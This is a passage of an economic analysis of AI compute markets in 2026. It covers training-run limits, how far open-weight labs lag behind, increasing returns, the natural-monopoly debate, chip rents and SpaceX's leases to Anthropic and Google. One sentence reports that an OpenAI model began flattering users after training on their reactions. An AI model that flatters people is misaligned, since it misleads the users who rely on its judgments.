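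A lab could instead give every chip as much text as before and make the whole batch ten times as large. Each batch is a sample from which the lab estimates how to adjust the parameters. Once the sample is large enough to give a good estimate, more text in the same step adds little, just as a pollster learns little from the millionth interview. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this with a simple rule:

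steps needed = S × (1 + B* / B)

S is the minimum number of steps needed, however large the batch, B is the batch size, and B* is a critical batch size that depends on the model and the task. At the critical size, a run needs 2S steps. With a batch ten times as large, it needs 1.1S. The run then finishes in 55% of the time but uses ten times as many chips, and therefore 5.5 times as much compute, to produce the same model.

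A longer run avoids both problems, but its methods can become outdated before it ends. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better methods double effective compute about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that starts a sixteen-month run today will finish with methods a quarter as efficient as the newest ones, unless it can change them partway through. A rival that waits a year and then trains for four months could get the same result with much less compute.

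Dylan Patel's estimates suggest that these limits are tight. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model in about two months on less than 200 megawatts, although it had several gigawatts in total. The reinforcement learning, he said, used even less power at any one time. He also said that it is hard to coordinate clusters and to train across several sites. In reinforcement learning, having the model make more attempts at a task doesn't necessarily improve it. He estimates that labs have used about half of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference.

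Judging by Kaplan's figure, 200 megawatts may be too high for a typical run. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts would run about 180,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, they would do nearly 4 × 10^26 operations in two months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than about a quarter of that. Mythos may have been an exception, or its run may have used much less than Patel's upper limit.

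On either figure, many organisations could afford the final run. Patel puts the basic cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt per year, so 200 megawatts for two months would cost $330–500 million. A newcomer would have more trouble working out what to run than paying for it, because it would need to fund its own failed experiments or learn from someone else's.

If a large lab has 5 gigawatts and its largest training run uses 0.2, one more chip will probably go to an experiment or to serving customers. The diminishing returns in a single run's scaling law then give little indication of what that chip is worth to the lab, and so of what it would bid. Patel expects the limits to loosen as labs automate more of their research and as models learn continually instead of in separate runs, so that training can use a larger share of a lab's compute.

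### Compute gaps and capability lags

Chinese labs provide a rough test of how much a compute shortage holds a developer back. Patel estimates that the leading ones have at most 100–200 megawatts each, except ByteDance, which has far more. He expects Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 to 50 times as much as labs such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Such a gap should produce a long lag if total compute determines how good a lab's models are. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, as in the Meek Models example. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute would then be about 15 months behind, and one with a fiftieth about 18 months. If the frontier moved more slowly, the lags would be longer, because the leader would have needed more time to build the same advantage.

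The measured lags are much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of today's open-weight models on benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, also a Chinese company, was the best open-weight model on the index Epoch AI uses for cybersecurity.

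The difference between three months and six or seven may come partly from timing. Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which the models had to attack three simulated networks. Kimi matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, four months before Kimi first came out. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

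Limits on single runs could explain much of the mismatch between compute and capability. If Anthropic used 200 megawatts for its largest run and a Chinese lab used 100, the gap in that run was twofold rather than 25-fold or more. At the growth rate assumed above, that gap means a lag of about three months. This is close to Raschka's 93 days, but the match is partly luck. Chinese labs often use worse chips, and a lab that put 100 megawatts into one run would have little left for research. Patel thinks the difference in compute hasn't mattered much so far.

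Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, yet Raschka found that its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. This supports the view that owning chips isn't enough. But Amazon rents many of its chips to others, so the comparison shows only that a company with access to far more compute can still produce a weaker model, and more compute might still have helped Moonshot.

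Copying makes the test harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It pays for the answers but not for the research that made them possible. If Chinese labs do this on a large scale, they may be only three months behind because they benefit from the leading labs' heavy spending. The short lag would then not show that the leaders' extra compute was of little use. Methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, which has a similar effect.

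Distillation and steeply diminishing returns both predict short lags, but only distillation predicts that the labs behind would fall further back if leading labs cut off access to their models. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the leading labs restrict what their public models will do, and this may be a sign of distillation. But Barry and Raschka used different benchmarks and compared different models at different dates, so their results are weak evidence either way.

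Raschka's comparison also covers only released models, so it understates how far ahead a leading lab is if the lab holds back its best model. Customers may also find a model less capable than its scores suggest if its developer trained it to do well on public benchmarks. Either practice would make the true lag longer than 93 days.

The length of the lag matters more for chip bids than the reason it is short. If customers can get an equally good open-weight model three months later, a lab has about three months to charge a premium for each advance. Copying can therefore reduce what a lab will pay for research chips, even if those chips would make its models much better.

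## Why a trained model earns more per chip as its use grows

The value of a three-month lead depends on how many customers a lab can serve in that time, because training costs the same however many requests the finished model answers. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 chips to train its models and the rest to serve customers, and each serving chip earns $40,000 a year. With 2,000 chips in total, the lab earns an average of $20,000 per chip. With 100,000, it earns $39,600 per chip.

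A falling average cost doesn't by itself raise the lab's bid, because one more chip still adds only $40,000. Growth raises the bid only if each chip also becomes more productive, and a lab with many customers has good reason to invest in that. If further training lets every serving chip do 10% more work, the lab with 2,000 chips gains $4 million a year and the lab with 100,000 gains $396 million. The large lab would quickly recover a training cost of $50 million, while the small one might never recover it.

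### Doubling both training and inference

Epoch AI derives a formula for this effect from two assumptions. The first is that doubling inference compute doubles output, because the lab can run twice as many copies of the same model. The second is that a lab can trade training compute for inference compute. If it trains with x times as much compute, it needs only 1/x^c as much inference compute to produce the same output. Together they imply:

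output = k × I × T^c

T is training compute, I is inference compute and k is a constant. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that c is around 1, though the estimate is very uncertain.

Suppose a lab spends 10^26 operations on training and another 10^26 on inference. If it doubles only the inference compute, it runs twice as many copies and output doubles. If it doubles only the training compute, each copy gets twice as much done per operation, and output again doubles. If it doubles both, output quadruples, so output rises with the square of total compute, much as a computer's power rose with the square of its cost under Grosch's law.

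Developers can use more compute in training so that a model needs less when it runs, either by training a small model on far more text than would otherwise be worthwhile or by having it learn from a larger model's answers. They can also use less compute in training and more later, for instance by having a model reason at length or make several attempts at each problem.

When c is 1, a lab gets the most output by dividing its compute equally between training and inference. A 60–40 split lowers output by 4% and a 70–30 split by 16%. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, which is close to the best split in the formula, though it may have chosen that split for other reasons.

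### How far the rule holds

The scaling law that Epoch AI re-estimated indicates the limits. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. A developer that has balanced model size and text optimally can halve the number of parameters and reach the same loss with about 26% more training compute. Cutting the parameters to a quarter takes about 4.5 times as much training compute, so c is close to 1 over the whole range. But no amount of text would bring a model with less than about 15% of the original parameters to the same loss.

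Other methods extend the range over which a lab can trade training compute for inference compute, but Epoch AI finds that even combined they usually cover only a few orders of magnitude. A lab that doubles both together keeps the ratio between them the same, so the trade only has to work near that ratio.

Even there, increasing returns must eventually end. If output rose with the square of compute forever, a large enough lab could produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. More training also eventually stops making a model noticeably better at any given task. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns to last for only some number of doublings.

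The formula also assumes that training compute grows with the number of chips, but the limits on single training runs may prevent this. If a lab doubles its chips but trains the same model, output only doubles. If training compute grows with the square root of the number of chips, and c is 1, output grows with the number of chips raised to the power of 1.5. Better methods found through experiments can also make every copy more efficient, but doubling the number of experiments may not double efficiency.

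### What falling prices do to revenue

Epoch AI sets price effects aside, but a lab that quadruples its output has to find buyers for it. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1% raises the quantity sold by about 2%. If e is the same at every price, revenue rises with output to the power 1 − 1/e. When output rises with the square of compute, this gives:

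revenue = k × compute^(2(1 − 1/e))

The table shows what happens when compute doubles and output quadruples.

| Elasticity e | New price, as a share of the old | Revenue | Returns exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | unchanged | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 1.6 times | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 4 | 71% | 2.8 times | 1.5 |

Production has increasing returns in every row, but revenue has increasing returns only when the elasticity is above 2. If c were 0.5 instead of 1, that threshold would be 3.

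A single lab faces more elastic demand than the industry does, because it can also take customers from its rivals. Suppose the market's elasticity is 1.5, all labs sell the same product, and one lab expands while its rivals keep their output fixed. Each chip the lab adds brings in more revenue than the one before until it supplies about 41% of the market, and its average revenue per chip keeps rising until it supplies 75%. If every lab doubled its compute, however, the industry's revenue would rise only 1.6-fold. A lab can therefore have increasing returns to its own growth even when the industry as a whole has diminishing returns.

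The real elasticity of demand is hard to infer from what has happened so far. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in the twenty months after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in an early 2026 interview (*Dario Amodei*) that the company's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025. Rising revenue alongside falling prices suggests elastic demand, but the models also became much more capable over those years, so customers might have bought far more output even at the old prices.

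Demand would limit a lab less if the lab used its output itself. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which AI systems manufacture chips and their owners use every new chip for more AI, so nothing has to be sold to customers who already have enough. When c is 1, doubling the stock of chips also doubles the rate at which the stock grows.

### The case for a natural monopoly

Costs also limit how many labs a market can support. A second lab that trains an equally good model pays the whole fixed cost again, even though copies of the first model could do the same work. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded from this that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. A general model also costs little to adapt to a new field, so one lab can serve lawyers, doctors and programmers more cheaply than three specialised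 labs can. They expected intense competition among labs behind the frontier, and thought governments might need to regulate the leading labs like public utilities.

When they wrote this, GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra calculated from users' ratings that OpenAI's best model would beat the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-ranked lab, only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Observers thought the labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another until the price equals the cost of one more unit.

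Two labs with identical models can't charge only the running cost indefinitely, because they would never recover what they spent on training. Investors may cover the losses for years, as they have so far. If the funding stops, some labs will have to leave the market, or their models must become different enough for each lab to charge more.

The two economists still expect economies of scale to favour concentration. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes how a small lead could grow. The developer of a popular model collects more data from users, who may also find switching inconvenient. A lab with the best AI could use it to develop the next generation faster than its rivals. That research advantage would depend on how much AI speeds up AI research and wouldn't require more customers.

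### Why a larger market may not bring in more firms

Growth in demand might solve the problem of fixed costs by making room for more firms. In a standard model where customers spend a fixed total and N equal firms choose quantities, each firm's profit before fixed costs is that total divided by N². If fixed costs are $1 billion per firm, a $16 billion market has room for four firms, and a market a hundred times as large has room for forty.

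The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this reasoning fails when firms buy quality with fixed spending. Improving a product brings more additional sales in a larger market, so every firm spends more on quality. If each firm in the larger market spent $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the market would again have room for only four. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries where firms advertised little, but where firms advertised heavily, a few kept large shares even in the biggest countries.

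The number of firms that survive depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises, where quality means how much customers will pay for a unit. In a simple version of Sutton's model, three firms can survive if doubling quality multiplies fixed costs by about six, and four can survive if it multiplies them by about 23, regardless of the size of the market. Diminishing returns to spending on quality therefore allow more firms to survive, because a rich firm gains less by outspending the others, but the number rises slowly.

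Halving a model's reducible loss takes nearly 50 times as much compute. If each halving doubled what customers paid, Sutton's model would support four labs but not quite a fifth. Nobody knows whether customers value lower loss that way, so the example only shows that even very steeply diminishing returns are compatible with a market of only a few firms.

Chip manufacturing has followed Sutton's pattern, with fewer companies at the frontier even as demand for chips has grown enormously over the decades. The blogger tmychow reports in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that 26 companies made chips at the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, but only three made 7-nanometre chips in 2020. A leading factory cost about $31 million in today's money in the late 1960s and costs around $20 billion now.

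tmychow expects the same to happen to AI labs if scaling laws hold, and estimates that a frontier model in 2028 would need a data centre costing $152–304 billion. Paying the upper figure would take all of Microsoft's cash plus four years of its free cash flow. These estimates assume a final training run about 300 times as expensive as GPT-4's, which looks too high given how little compute Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. But the compute labs spend on research is also a fixed cost of quality, and Sutton's argument applies equally to it.

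### Fast followers

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think the fixed cost of matching the leader is much less of a barrier than it appears (*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, 2026). They note that OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for a better model in late 2024. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they write, a second railway could soon have undercut the first.

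They also doubt that popular models will pull ahead by collecting users' data. Labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in virtual environments, where engineers set problems whose answers a computer can check. A small lab with good engineers can build good environments without many users. Training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people.

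Some customers also prefer Claude's manner while others prefer ChatGPT's, and a company may pay for both. This weakens the earlier calculation, in which a lab's returns increased until it had 41% of the market, because it assumed customers would switch freely to whichever lab expanded.

Goldstein and Salib's comparison of costs with revenue is less convincing. They compare a possible $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models and $13 billion in revenue. But the final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model, as Anthropic's heavy spending on research compute illustrates. When critics objected that DeepSeek's $5 million also left out research, Goldstein and Salib answered that anyone can now repeat the result without repeating the research. That is true for a follower, but a lab that wants to be first still has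 to pay for the research.

Fast followers have come close to the frontier. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models on Artificial Analysis's index when it was released in July 2026. It is less clear whether being close is enough to win customers. A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (2026) found that closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can easily switch to cheaper open models.

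Frank Nagle, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that many companies wrongly believe open models perform badly or expose private data. If he is right, open models should gain customers as buyers learn more about them. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, instead describes coding agents as the first very large market that will keep paying a substantial premium for better models. The OpenRouter figure predates Kimi K3 and excludes companies that run open models on their own chips or buy directly from a lab.

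Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about competition, chips may not spread widely. They imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% as profit, because competition holds prices close to the cost of energy and compute. None would have monopoly power, but together they would spend almost $40 trillion a year, presumably much of it on chips and the power to run them. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. Barnett (2026) covers those markets too, and finds little basis for antitrust action at this stage because large platforms compete with one another and with specialists.

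### Three or four providers

Amodei, who runs one of the companies likely to survive, expects "three, maybe four" providers of AI, an outcome between monopoly and open competition. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the closest comparison is cloud computing, where a newcomer might need $100 billion and rare skills, and would reduce the industry's profits by entering. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, so competition need not push profits to zero.

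Amodei's simplified example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a profit of $2 billion, but its developer can still lose money that year if it is already spending $10 billion on the next one. He expects labs to become profitable when training budgets stop growing so quickly. Until then, a newcomer has to finance losses of this size, while established labs can put their revenue towards them.

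Amodei's case for limiting the training budget rests on diminishing returns. He describes a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference that supports $150 billion of revenue. Moving $20 billion from inference to training would make the training budget only 1.4 times as large, and the lab would lose $60 billion of revenue if it had enough customers to use that inference.

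He describes the returns to training as logarithmic, which makes them much weaker than in Epoch AI's formula. Each doubling of training compute would add a fixed amount to what a copy can do. If a doubling raised the value of each copy's work from 10 to 11, a lab that doubled both training and inference would produce 2.2 times as much value, compared with four times in Epoch AI's example. Returns would still increase, but only slightly, and a modest fall in price would turn them into diminishing returns in revenue.

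Amodei said his own forecast might fail if AI models become able to build new AI models, because the skills that now protect the leading labs would then be available to anyone with enough compute. Patel added that few technologies spread as fast as new methods in AI. Amodei replied that by the time models can build other models, AI would be removing barriers to entry throughout the economy.

### Who gains from free models

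Open-weight models make the training free to everyone except the developer. In August 2026 people began to dispute whether such models would be enough to prevent concentration. The investor Gavin Baker had said on the podcast *All-In* that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company left. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, denied this, and Amodei joined the argument on X.

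Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws rather than regulation. He thought open-weight models help somewhat but "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the frontier labs and perhaps hardware suppliers. He hoped well-designed rules would constrain the leading labs and still leave room for open models. Fortune (2026) reports that he also distinguished this tendency toward concentration from a future with only one or a few companies.

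In a July statement for Anthropic, he had already called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the compute needed to run it. But when the model is free and compute is scarce, the owner of the compute can charge most of what the model is worth.

Open weights remove one advantage of size. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same training, so T in Epoch AI's formula is the same for all of them and output rises only in proportion to inference compute. A start-up with one rack can get nearly as much from each chip as a company with a million chips, though the larger company may pay less for its chips and leave fewer of them idle. The returns exponent is about 1 before accounting for any fall in prices. A firm with more chips can run more copies of the model, as Amodei says, but this gives it no reason to bid more for the next chip than the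 start-up would.

To justify its research, a closed lab must earn more from each chip that serves customers than a company that runs a free model and does no research. If the lab uses half of its chips for research, each serving chip must earn twice as much for the lab to match that company's earnings per chip overall. If only a third of its chips serve customers, each must earn three times as much. The lab can accept less for a while if it expects the research to pay off later.

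Catalini replied to Amodei that a shortage of chips is easier to overcome than a monopoly in software. He agrees that compute and chips are the obvious scarce inputs if models become free. But he argues that anyone can see a physical bottleneck and invest in removing it, and he points out that labs, cloud companies, chipmakers and governments are all looking for new supply.

Catalini's main precedent is the American railways. After years of overbuilding and price wars, the Panic of 1893 pushed more than 100 of them into receivership, but the tracks stayed in use. Estimates for 1890 put the railways' private return at 3.5% a year and their return to society at 48%. Railway companies were also vulnerable to their largest customers. When the Pennsylvania Railroad's affiliate moved into oil refining, Standard Oil sent its freight by rival lines and later bought the affiliate's assets. He expects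 companies with valuable data and customers to treat AI labs the same way, by sending work to whichever model suits them best.

A railway line built in 1890 could carry freight for decades, but a chip may be obsolete within a few years, so bankrupt AI investors would leave less behind than bankrupt railway investors did. The power connections, buildings and chip factories would last longer than the chips.

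If a few labs can pay the most for compute, they can also rent most of the new chips. Some of the investors Catalini expects to break the bottleneck are the labs themselves. His argument is therefore stronger against a lasting monopoly among suppliers than against the leading labs holding a high share of compute. He also doesn't say how long the temporary concentration he expects from shortages might last.

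## How the leading labs outbid other users of chips

Until recently, AI labs paid for most of their chips with investors' money. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. By his estimates, a megawatt of compute now costs $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has brought in as much as $50 million a year in revenue for each megawatt that serves customers, a difference that can pay for more compute.

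### From revenue to bids

Suppose a lab rents 100 megawatts at $12 million each and uses 40 of them to serve customers, the share Patel gives for the labs so far. If each of those 40 brings in $50 million, the lab collects $2 billion. After paying $1.2 billion in rent, it has $800 million left, enough to rent about 67 more megawatts if it has no other expenses. A company that collects $14 million from each of the 100 megawatts would have only $200 million left after rent.

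These are one analyst's estimates, and they vary. Elsewhere in the interview he put the labs' revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt and Anthropic's at over $60 million. Anthropic's accounts support the general size of the gap. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 144% on the first, which makes about $16 billion for the half-year. Less than a third of the half-year's $8.9 billion compute bill went on serving customers, so each dollar of compute spent on serving them brought in more than $5 of revenue.

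The ratio is much lower when compute for research is included. Forlini (2026) calculates in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that in the second quarter Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds.

Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that compute sells for a quarter of what Anthropic could earn from it. He suggested that in a settled market the price would rise until it almost matched those earnings. Diminishing returns could explain the gap. If the value of an amount of compute C is a × C^b, one more unit is worth b times as much as the average unit. A lab that earned an average of $50 million per megawatt, and bought until the next megawatt was worth $12 million, would have a b of 0.24.

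A shortage could also explain it. If Anthropic wanted more compute at $12 million but couldn't find any, the next megawatt would be worth more than that to the company, and its exponent would be higher. The prices labs pay when competing for scarce capacity are therefore better evidence of their bids than their average revenue is.

### What chips rented for in 2026

Rents rose for most of the year. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30% by May. Dwarkesh Patel later wrote in a blog post that spot rents, which customers pay when they rent without a long contract, had risen more than 40% since a low in February. The 48% rise in B200 rents that Parekh reported came between late August and late November, shortly before contract rents for Nvidia's newest chips began to fall. These figures cover different chips and contracts, so they can't be combined into a total for the year.

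Two labs paid far more than the usual rate. In May SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later it agreed to rent Google about 110,000 for $920 million a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). That comes to about $5.30 an hour per chip for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google. Anthropic's chips were cheaper partly because many of them were older. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Google's rent was about twice the spot price for the same kinds of chip.

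Dylan Patel puts the two leases at $25 million and $40 million per megawatt, or roughly two and three times the ordinary cost. If Anthropic used its new chips to serve customers, and its existing chips earned $50 million per megawatt, its exponent was at least 0.5. Its returns may still have been diminishing, but it could outbid anyone who expected to earn less than $25 million per megawatt.

Anthropic later rented much more from SpaceX. Its contracts with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029 (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

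Much of the premium was for speed, since a large data centre can take years to build and SpaceX's was already running. Google described its lease as "bridge capacity" for growing demand from businesses that use Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Google agreed to pay heavily for the leased chips even though it already owns more AI chips than any other company.

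Dylan Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Cloud companies usually need a tenant to sign before they can borrow the money to build, so they agree on a price long before the chips are running. Only a few companies can afford to build first and look for a tenant later.

### Why SpaceX rented chips to its rivals

SpaceX built its Colossus data centres in the Memphis area to train and run Grok. Grok lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in ability and revenue, and in 2025 SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX's original leases of the chips to Anthropic and Google were worth about $26 billion a year, more than the whole company had earned in 2025. Keeping the chips would have been better for SpaceX only if Grok could earn more than $25–40 million per megawatt with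 them, or if Grok's future seemed valuable enough to justify giving up the lease income.

SpaceX could rent out chips while still developing Grok. According to a passage of its share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 at its newer site, Colossus II, while it rented other capacity to customers. It can also take chips back with 90 days' notice if Grok needs them.

The leases suggest that hoarding chips to hold back a competitor becomes more expensive as the competitor's revenue rises. SpaceX would have given up $15 billion a year by refusing Anthropic, which might have found chips elsewhere. Even rivals have a strong reason to sell to a lab that is willing to pay twice the usual price.

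Dylan Patel describes SpaceX and Meta as hoarding compute, by which he means that they build it before they have a customer and decide later whether to use it or rent it out. This kind of hoarding delays a sale and raises the price, but it doesn't necessarily keep chips from anyone. Meta was discussing leasing compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to a Reuters report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez.

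SpaceX was unusual, however, in having spare chips, a weaker model and a large loss to cover. A leading lab would have no comparable reason to rent out its compute if it earned more from that compute than any tenant could. SpaceX has also kept building, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that the company's AI business invested more than twice its revenue in the third quarter.

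### A software engineer on one chip

Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's premiums are small compared with future ones. He estimates that if an AI system running on a single H100-equivalent could do everything a human software engineer does, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is about $28.50 an hour, or 15 times the spot price when he wrote. A lab with such a model could pay many times today's rents and still make a profit, while a newcomer without revenue would find it very hard to get chips.

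He already sees signs of this in Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold in a year while labs' compute grew threefold. For both trends to continue, he writes, labs would have to earn higher margins, compute would have to become more expensive, or a larger share of it would have to serve customers. He also infers strong economies of scale in selling AI models.

If compute alone had caused the growth in revenue, the returns exponent would be about 2.1, because 3^2.1 is roughly 10. But Anthropic's models also improved during the year, and more companies learned how to use them. Those changes raise the productivity term *a* in the formula, so a lab that tripled its chips now would not necessarily earn ten times as much.

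One objection to the $250,000 figure is that the price of software work would fall if AI did much more of it. If the elasticity of demand for software work were 1, the amount done would have to grow fifteenfold to bring a chip's earnings down to the current rent. At an elasticity of 2, it would have to grow 225-fold. AI compute has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the fifteenfold increase would take about two and a half years, if AI did most of the work and the share of chips doing it stayed the same.

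Dwarkesh Patel raises this objection himself, using the example of 10 million extra engineers. He answers that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, because more workers allow more specialisation and invention. He admits that AI might arrive too fast and in numbers too large for this to hold. The comparison seems weak for a single occupation. Immigrants arrive over years and take many kinds of job, whereas a lab could put millions of copies of one model to work as programmers within months.

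A reader of the post raised a different limit. Software can be written and tested entirely on computers, but a new drug still has to go through human trials, however quickly AI designs it. The reader thought a chip might earn $250,000 when AI first replaced engineers and $50,000 later. Even the lower figure is three times the spot price, so the leading labs could still outbid most current users if they kept much of the income.

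The leading labs might not keep the gains from their AI engineers. If several labs had equally good AI engineers, competition would push the price of the engineers' work down towards the cost of the chips. But the labs would also compete for those chips, raising chip rents. More of the gain would then go to chip owners and less to the labs, while users with less profitable applications would still have to pay the higher rent.

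### How expensive chips can favour the best model

Higher rents may also widen the leading labs' advantage over cheaper models through the Alchian–Allen effect. When the same cost is added to a good product and a poor one, the good product becomes cheaper relative to the poor one, so buyers shift towards it. For example, if good apples cost twice as much as poor ones at the orchard, and shipping costs the same for both, a customer far away pays less than twice as much for the good ones.

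For AI, the fixed cost is chip time. Suppose an ordinary model and the best model each need an hour on one chip to do a job, and their developers charge $1 and $4 respectively on top of the chip time. When chip time costs $2 an hour, the job costs $3 with the ordinary model and $6 with the best one, twice as much. When chip time costs $20 an hour, the job costs $21 with the ordinary model and $24 with the best one, only 14% more.

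Dwarkesh Patel adds that a weaker model may need more chip time for the same result, for instance because it makes more mistakes and has to try again. The table assumes that the ordinary model needs an hour and a half of chip time and that its developer still charges $1.

| Price of an hour of chip time | Total cost with the ordinary model | Most the best lab can charge on top of its own hour |
|---|---|---|
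| $2 | $4 | $2 |
| $10 | $16 | $6 |
| $20 | $31 | $11 |

The best lab's maximum charge rises from $2 to $11, although its model is no better. As a share of the total price, the charge falls from half to about a third. So expensive chips raise the lab's income per job, but the multiple of the market rent that it can afford stays bounded. In this example, it falls towards 1.5, the ratio of the two models' chip times.

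A small model can benefit from the same effect. If it can do an easy job in six minutes of chip time and the best model takes an hour, using the small model saves $1.80 when an hour costs $2 and $18 when an hour costs $20. Higher compute prices increase the advantage of whichever model needs the least chip time to finish a job properly. That may be the most capable model for a difficult programming task, but it probably isn't for sorting emails.

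### Who is priced out

Applications that earn little per hour of chip time become unprofitable first when chip rents rise. Dwarkesh Patel's example is low-quality short videos made by AI. Services that make these videos can exist while compute is cheap, but if the same chips could do the work of engineers, the services would have to charge viewers or advertisers far more than they do now.

He acknowledges that people have often been wrong about scarcity. In a famous bet, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the prices of several metals would rise in the decade before 1990, and the economist Julian Simon won when they fell. High prices had encouraged mining companies and their customers to find more metal or use less of it. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the supply of compute responds more slowly. He breaks its threefold yearly growth into three factors:

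1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

Better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 and new factories a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from AI's growing share of advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. He expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. The share left for everything else, including the processors in expensive phones and laptops, would fall from 40% to 14%. Even if total production grew by 20%, other products would get nearly 60% fewer of these wafers.

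Memory has a similar problem, because AI servers, phones and computers all need large amounts of it. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), IDC forecast in December that the average smartphone price would rise by about 29% in 2026, and that shipments of both phones and PCs would fall by about 14%. It expected about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

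Cheap phones are affected most, probably because memory makes up more of their cost and their buyers can least afford a price increase. People who never bid for an AI chip can lose out to those who do, because the same factories supply both groups.

Taking capacity from phones adds to the supply of AI chips, which helps small AI companies as well as large labs. But this can't continue for long, because once 86% of 3-nanometre wafers go to AI chips, taking the rest would increase the supply by only 16%. On Dwarkesh Patel's figures, better chips and new factories alone would increase compute by about 70% a year, so labs that wanted to grow faster would have to take more compute from other AI users.

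### The floor under rival bids

Other users can pay more for chips than one might expect, because companies can host open-weight models such as Kimi at a profit. Chip owners therefore have little reason to rent to a lab for less than those companies would pay. Dylan Patel thinks such hosting has already helped push up rents.

If many more companies start hosting, either the price of the model's output will fall or rents will rise, until hosting earns only an ordinary profit. The floor on rents therefore depends on what customers will pay for the output of the best open-weight model. If open-weight models improve enough that hosting them earns $25 million per megawatt, a lab will have to pay at least that much for compute that others also want, however good its own model is.

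Dylan Patel expects that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to pay rents of $25–50 million per megawatt to take 70% or more of the new supply in 2028. The next table shows how much a lab would have to earn from each megawatt it uses to serve customers if it paid these rents for all its compute. The table leaves out salaries and other costs.

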